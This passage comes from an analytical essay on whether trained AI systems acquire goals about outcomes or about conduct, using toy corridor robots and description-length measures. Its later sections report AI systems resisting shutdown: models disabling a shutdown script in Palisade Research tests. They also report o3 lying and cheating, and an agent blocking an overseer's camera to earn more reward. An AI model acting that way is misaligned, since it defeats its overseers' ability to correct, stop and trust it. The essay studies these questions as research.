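Another commenter answered that the case for danger has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, which the argument has to give a reason for. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resist shutdown. Shah's point was that the second part isn't enough without the first. Training on outcomes is a good reason to believe the first part, but that developers will train AIs this way is a prediction, and it doesn't follow from coherence. This commenter strongly expects powerful AIs to care almost entirely about outcomes, but thinks the lack of a proof leaves open other possibilities that matter for alignment.

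A third participant objected that the term "coherence arguments" has always covered a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's. That objection is about the label. The two sides agree that the argument needs some claim about training, and the remaining question is how much we can conclude from the fact that a system was trained on outcomes.

A useful test case from the same discussion is a pretend stock market in a classroom where the pupils don't care about ending up with money and only want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers. They will ignore obvious opportunities for profit. Someone replied that these pupils will soon run out of money, leaving only traders who behave coherently. This is right if traders need money to continue, but if the teacher gives everyone new money each morning, the pupils can go on chasing funny numbers all year.

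So training removes a preference over histories only if acting on it lowers the score. Suppose the robot in the corridor earns a reward for ending in cell 2. A robot that insists on the route "move, wait, move" earns as much as one that doesn't care how it gets there, so the reward doesn't select against the preference. If the reward is for ending in cell 3, a robot that refuses to move on step 2 loses the reward, and training will tend to remove the refusal.

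Even then, the robot might not acquire a goal about cell 3. It could instead learn the rule "move on every step", which is about its own actions and also earns full reward in this corridor. We would have to block the corridor or change its length to find out which it had learned.

Training can also score conduct. Suppose the reward is the number of the final cell, minus 2 if the robot moves on step 2. A robot that always moves earns 3 − 2 = 1, and one that waits on step 2 earns 2. Yudkowsky's argument then supports the opposite conclusion, because training would remove an unconstrained desire for high-numbered cells.

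Results are often easier to score than conduct. A firm that trains an AI to trade shares can find out the day's profit that evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Suppose a supervisor notices a move on step 2 with probability q. Moving then earns 3 − 2q on average, so waiting earns more only if q is above 1/2. Raising the penalty from 2 to 10 lowers that threshold to 1/10. But no penalty affects violations the supervisor never notices, and training may teach the robot to commit those.

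An overseer can score conduct by judging each action when the agent takes it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MONA*, where the agent maximises its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval and ignores later rewards. In one of their small worlds, a robot pushes boxes into a hole, and a camera is supposed to stop it after the first box. An agent with ordinary training learned to block the camera so that it could push in more boxes. The agent trained on approval didn't, because blocking the camera only brought reward several steps later.

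Different training rewards can explain the same behaviour after training. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes discusses reports that OpenAI's model o3 lied and cheated when people used it, even though training was over and there was no reward to gain. Perhaps o3 had sometimes earned rewards by cheating during training. Or perhaps cheating was never rewarded, but rewarding correct answers still pushed the model towards a ruthless pursuit of results that carried over to other situations. Byrnes points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o3 earned rewards by cheating.

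On the second explanation, training that never rewarded a broken rule still produced a system that breaks rules. We can read the domain of the reward function from the record of rewards without assuming anything about goals. To infer the domain of the system's own goal from that, we need a theory of how training generalises, and people don't yet agree on one.

### What the learner can already describe

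Companies usually train a language model to predict human text before they reward it for completing tasks. By the time the rewards start, the model has probably learned to represent paperclips, promises, lies and requests to stop. So it seems natural to measure how much information a goal adds to what the model has already learned. If m is the language model's model of the world, this measure is K(goal | m), the length of the shortest program that produces the goal given m as input.

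This has an advantage over measuring from nothing, because the choice of language matters less when the learner already knows a lot. K(goal) can differ between two universal machines by the length of an interpreter, which may be hundreds or thousands of bits. If m already contains both interpreters, each machine can simulate the other with a short instruction such as "use the interpreter stored at this place". If that instruction takes 30 bits, K(goal | m) can differ between them by at most 30 bits.

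But 30 bits can still reverse the order of two short goals. Under the rule that each extra bit halves a goal's weight, 30 extra bits divide the weight by about a billion.

The order in which a system acquires goals and concepts also matters. If it develops something like a goal before it has a concept of being told to stop, deference is harder to learn because the system must then learn that concept as well. A language model's usual order of training favours deference more than that of a robot that learns everything from rewards.

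Having a concept also doesn't determine which version of it ends up in the goal. The model may have separate concepts for "a stop signal appears", "the user types the word stop" and "an authorised person wants me to stop". Only the last is what people want, but if each has a 20-bit name, the lengths of the names give no reason to expect one rather than another.

This approach also makes the choice between domains look artificial. A rich world model can describe final states, the agent's own actions and what would have happened otherwise, so it gives no reason to favour outcomes over histories. We can only ask how long each concept's description is in a particular system, and there is no agreed method for measuring this in a neural network. Researchers could count the training examples needed to instil each goal, but that would measure how easily the goal is learned under one training method,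 not its description length.

### Counting the whole agent

Moving a concept from the goal into the state readout can make the goal shorter. Perhaps we should therefore measure the goal, readout, planner and world model together, which gives the length of a program for the whole policy. A policy is the same kind of object whether or not we describe it with a utility function, so the comparison no longer depends on the domain.

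Suppose a planner takes 10,000 bits, a world model a million, an outcome goal 20 and a side-constraint 30. The agent takes 1,010,020 bits without the constraint and 1,010,050 with it. The halving rule depends on the number of extra bits, which is 30, and not on their percentage of the total. The shared parts cancel, but the estimate of 30 bits still depends on the language.

Total length makes a large difference when one agent can do without a part that the other needs. A robot could get out of a maze by keeping one hand on the wall, which requires no map, planner or concept of an exit. This rule of conduct takes far fewer bits to specify than an agent that plans a route. So if we count everything, agents with only simple rules of conduct are the shortest. But they are bad at most difficult tasks, so training for competence may require a planner. Once every candidate has one, its length cancels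 out of the comparison again.

We could count running time as well as length. A standard measure due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin adds the logarithm of a program's running time:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : M(p) = x }.

An agent that searches every possible future of a 200-step corridor has to consider two actions and two colours at each step. That makes 4^200 futures, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 400, so the search adds about 400 bits. The rule "never move on steps 101 to 150" leaves only one action to consider on each of those 50 steps, which divides the number of futures by 2^50 and so removes 50 bits from the search. If the rule takes 20 bits to write, the total for the agent with the constraint is 30 bits lower than for the agent without it.

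Real agents don't search exhaustively, so we can't reliably predict a robot's goals from this sum. But it does show that whether a constraint raises or lowers the total can depend on whether we count time, even when we count the whole agent. Counting everything also doesn't separate the planner from the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann found that an agent that wants nothing and follows a routine has nearly the same total length as one that wants to follow the routine.

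### Which goal predicts best

A goal should help us predict behaviour in new environments, where a list of past responses is no use.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a measure in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. Given a system's behaviour, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it is an agent rather than a device. They illustrate the method with an object moving around a small grid.

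For example, suppose a robot in a room with 100 cells always takes the shortest route to its charger. Describing it as a device takes a table that gives one of four directions for each cell, at 2 bits per cell, or 200 bits. Describing it as an agent takes about 7 bits to name the charger's cell and perhaps 50 for a route-planner. If shorter descriptions get higher prior probabilities, the robot is much more likely to be an agent than a device. If the robot always goes north instead, the device description is better, because "go north" takes only 2 bits.

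A policy-matching utility does badly in a comparison of this kind. The utility has to contain the whole 200-bit table, and the agent description also has to include the planner that consults it, for a total of at least 250 bits. Describing a system as an agent that wants to follow its own table is always worse than describing it as a device, because the planner adds length without changing the predictions.

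This is a good reason to set policy-matching utilities aside, and it doesn't require assuming that agents care only about outcomes. Suppose the robot goes to its charger but always walks round a carpet. A goal about the charger alone fails to predict the detours. If adding "never cross the carpet" takes 20 bits, and each detour had a probability of 1/16 without that clause, then each detour provides 4 bits of evidence for the clause, and five detours are enough to justify adding it.

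It is harder to test whether the clause is about conduct. The robot may instead want to arrive with clean wheels, which is a fact about the final state. We can test this by putting covers on its wheels. If it still goes round the carpet, it may want the carpet to be unworn at the end, which we can test by laying a sheet of glass over it. Each experiment can separate one goal from another, but there will always be a more detailed description of the final state that nobody has tested yet. Predictions therefore help us distinguish between particular goals more than between domains.

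MacDermott and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the dependence on the domain explicit. For a given utility function, the measure uses a hypothetical agent that achieves a certain average utility but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The score is how much better this hypothetical agent predicts the real agent's actions than a uniform guess would. The user can supply one utility function, a class of them, or a set of variables that the utility may depend on. For a class, the score is that of the highest-scoring function in it.

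In the corridor, a uniform guess gives each of the eight sequences of actions a probability of 1/8, so a perfect prediction of all three actions is worth 3 bits. Scored in bits, three of the robots come out as follows:

| Robot | Utilities over final cells | Utilities over histories |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 3 | 3 |
| Always does "wait, move, wait" | 1.42 | 3 |
| Moves until the first red light, then waits | 0.31 | 3 |

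Only one sequence of actions leads to cell 3, so a robot that aims for cell 3 is completely predictable. Three sequences lead to cell 1, and a utility over cells doesn't determine which of them the robot will choose. At best, it raises the probability of "wait, move, wait" from 1/8 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(8/3), or 1.42 bits. The gain is even smaller for the robot that obeys the light, because its final cell varies.

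When utility is defined over histories, all three robots get the maximum score, because the class includes the policy-matching utility for each of them. Orseau's approach can penalise such a utility for its length, but this measure does not. It shows how goal-directed a robot is with respect to a domain we have already chosen.

The measure's allowance for randomness is still useful. If one in ten of an agent's actions is random, a short utility function may predict the other nine very well, even though no short one will account for every action.

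We could require the utility function to predict behaviour in environments it wasn't fitted to. A robot that keeps a hand on the wall of a maze looks as if it wants to get out, if every wall connects to the outer one. But if it starts beside a free-standing block, it will circle the block forever, which a desire to get out doesn't predict. The rule of keeping a hand on the wall predicts this robot's behaviour better than the goal of getting out, while the goal is the better predictor for a robot that plans its route. The better description therefore depends on the robot, and anyone who claims that advanced AIs will be like the second robot needs evidence about those AIs.

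### Who expects goals about outcomes

Two commenters on Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom and Doom 2* thought it misrepresented Yudkowsky as expecting pure consequentialists. One said that the utility functions Yudkowsky has in mind score whole trajectories of the universe, and that he uses "consequentialism" to mean something closer to searching for solutions. Byrnes added a note about the disagreement but remained unconvinced. He suggested that if Yudkowsky did mean trajectories, many of Yudkowsky's devoted readers had got the wrong impression.

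If the commenters are right, Yudkowsky's view depends on what happens when someone tries to write down a corrigible utility function over trajectories, not on a narrow domain. The commenter who defended him expects such a function to be quite complex, so a system would be unlikely to learn it. The argument then depends again on how complex the function is to describe and on which concepts the learner already has.

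Another argument in the same discussion is that an AI that objects to committing murder itself has no obvious reason to build the same objection into its successor, while an AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to build a successor that wants this too. The commenter compares the first attitude to disgust at picking up insects, since someone who feels it may be happy for another person or a robot to pick them up instead.

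The argument is plausible for rules that mention only the agent's own acts. Such a rule can be extended to cover building something that breaks it, though this makes the rule longer. Byrnes replied that people have a notion of responsibility that works this way, since someone who builds a robot to kill you is a bad friend even if they never pull a trigger. He also mentioned the desire that people continuously keep their power. This desire doesn't refer to the agent, so a successor can share it, and it concerns the whole course of events rather than just the end. So the goals that survive the change to a new system may be those that don't depend on who is acting, and these can be about histories as well as final states.

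Others argue that we build intelligent agents because we know what result we want but not how to get it, so we have to specify the result. But we usually know something about the method too. We may not know how to raise a company's profits, but we know we don't want it done through fraud.

This is one reason some writers expect developers to build in limits on conduct. Employers set such limits even for people whose values they trust, because those people may miscalculate the consequences of their actions. One writer estimates the cost of a method for AI in which developers train one agent without constraints, then train a second to imitate it except where that would break a rule. Very roughly, two training runs cost twice as much as one, which the writer considers expensive but not prohibitive. The method doesn't help if the first agent is dangerous enough to do serious harm before developers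 can train the second.

*Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a system that fits neither picture. Training may teach it many tactics that people use and ways to combine them, so that it pursues results effectively within a familiar range of tasks. But if its training included nothing like taking control of more computer chips, it might never think of doing so. A pure planner with a list of forbidden strategies could behave the same way on familiar tasks, but it would find that strategy if the list left it out. The system with learned tactics may have no single utility function whose domain we could ask about.

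### Experiments on trained systems

Thornley and his colleagues have tried to train agents to be neutral about run length, as his proposal requires. Simple agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to make a run last longer. The researchers grouped runs into series and reduced the reward for a given length the more often the agent had already chosen it in that series. The agents learned to collect coins effectively in runs of each length and to choose between the lengths more or less at random.

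A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose a series has two runs, each worth 1, but the second is worth only 0.9 if it has the same length as the first. The agent can't remember the first run, so it has to use the same rule both times. If it always chooses long runs, it earns 1.9. If it tosses a fair coin, the lengths differ half the time, and it earns

½ × 2 + ½ × 1.9 = 1.95.

No other probability does as well. The earlier result that randomising is never the only best policy doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the agent could see its whole history, and this agent can't.

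The example also shows that this behaviour is weak evidence of what the agent prefers. An agent with no preference between short and long runs would choose at random. So would an agent that wanted the highest total reward for the series, a goal that an ordinary utility function can represent. The two would behave differently if they could remember their earlier choices, because the second would then alternate between short and long runs.

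Larger models have been tested on shutdown itself. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems to solve. Partway through, the models were told that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade reported that o3 disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also asked the model to allow itself to be shut down, it disabled the script in 7 of 100.

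o3's resistance to shutdown could mean that it had an outcome goal of finishing the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suggested instead that the models had two conflicting instructions and guessed which one mattered more. When they told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. That looks more like deference to a confusing request than a desire to stay on. But a later 2025 paper from Palisade found that several models sometimes interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, in one case in 97 per cent of runs.

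Either a model with a strong habit of getting around obstacles or one that was trying to follow instructions but misjudged them could produce all of these results. A model that optimized only for outcomes might also comply whenever the prompt suggested somebody would notice if it didn't. More tests can narrow down these possibilities, for example by varying what the model stands to lose by stopping or whether it appears that anyone will check.

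The evidence from behaviour is also one-sided, because it can show that a domain is too narrow but never that histories are too wide. If the corridor robot in cell 1 reliably stops after red and moves on after green, no strict preferences over the four final cells can explain both choices. But the policy-matching utility over histories fits whatever the robot does. Anyone who prefers the narrowest domain that fits the data is therefore relying on a preference for simplicity and a view about which differences between states count.

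Grace argues that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour, so an agent can be incoherent even if an observer could invent preferences that fit its choices. So we might look inside the system to find out what it evaluates. This would be a fact about the machine, and we could discover it without assuming that agents care about outcomes or about conduct.

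In some designs, part of the answer is in the code. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has a hand-written search procedure that uses a learned function to estimate how good each imagined position is. We can see from the code that the function receives a description of a state. But MuZero also learns how to compute that description from past observations, so the description could include a record of how the game reached that point. To check, we would have to know what the numbers in the description mean.
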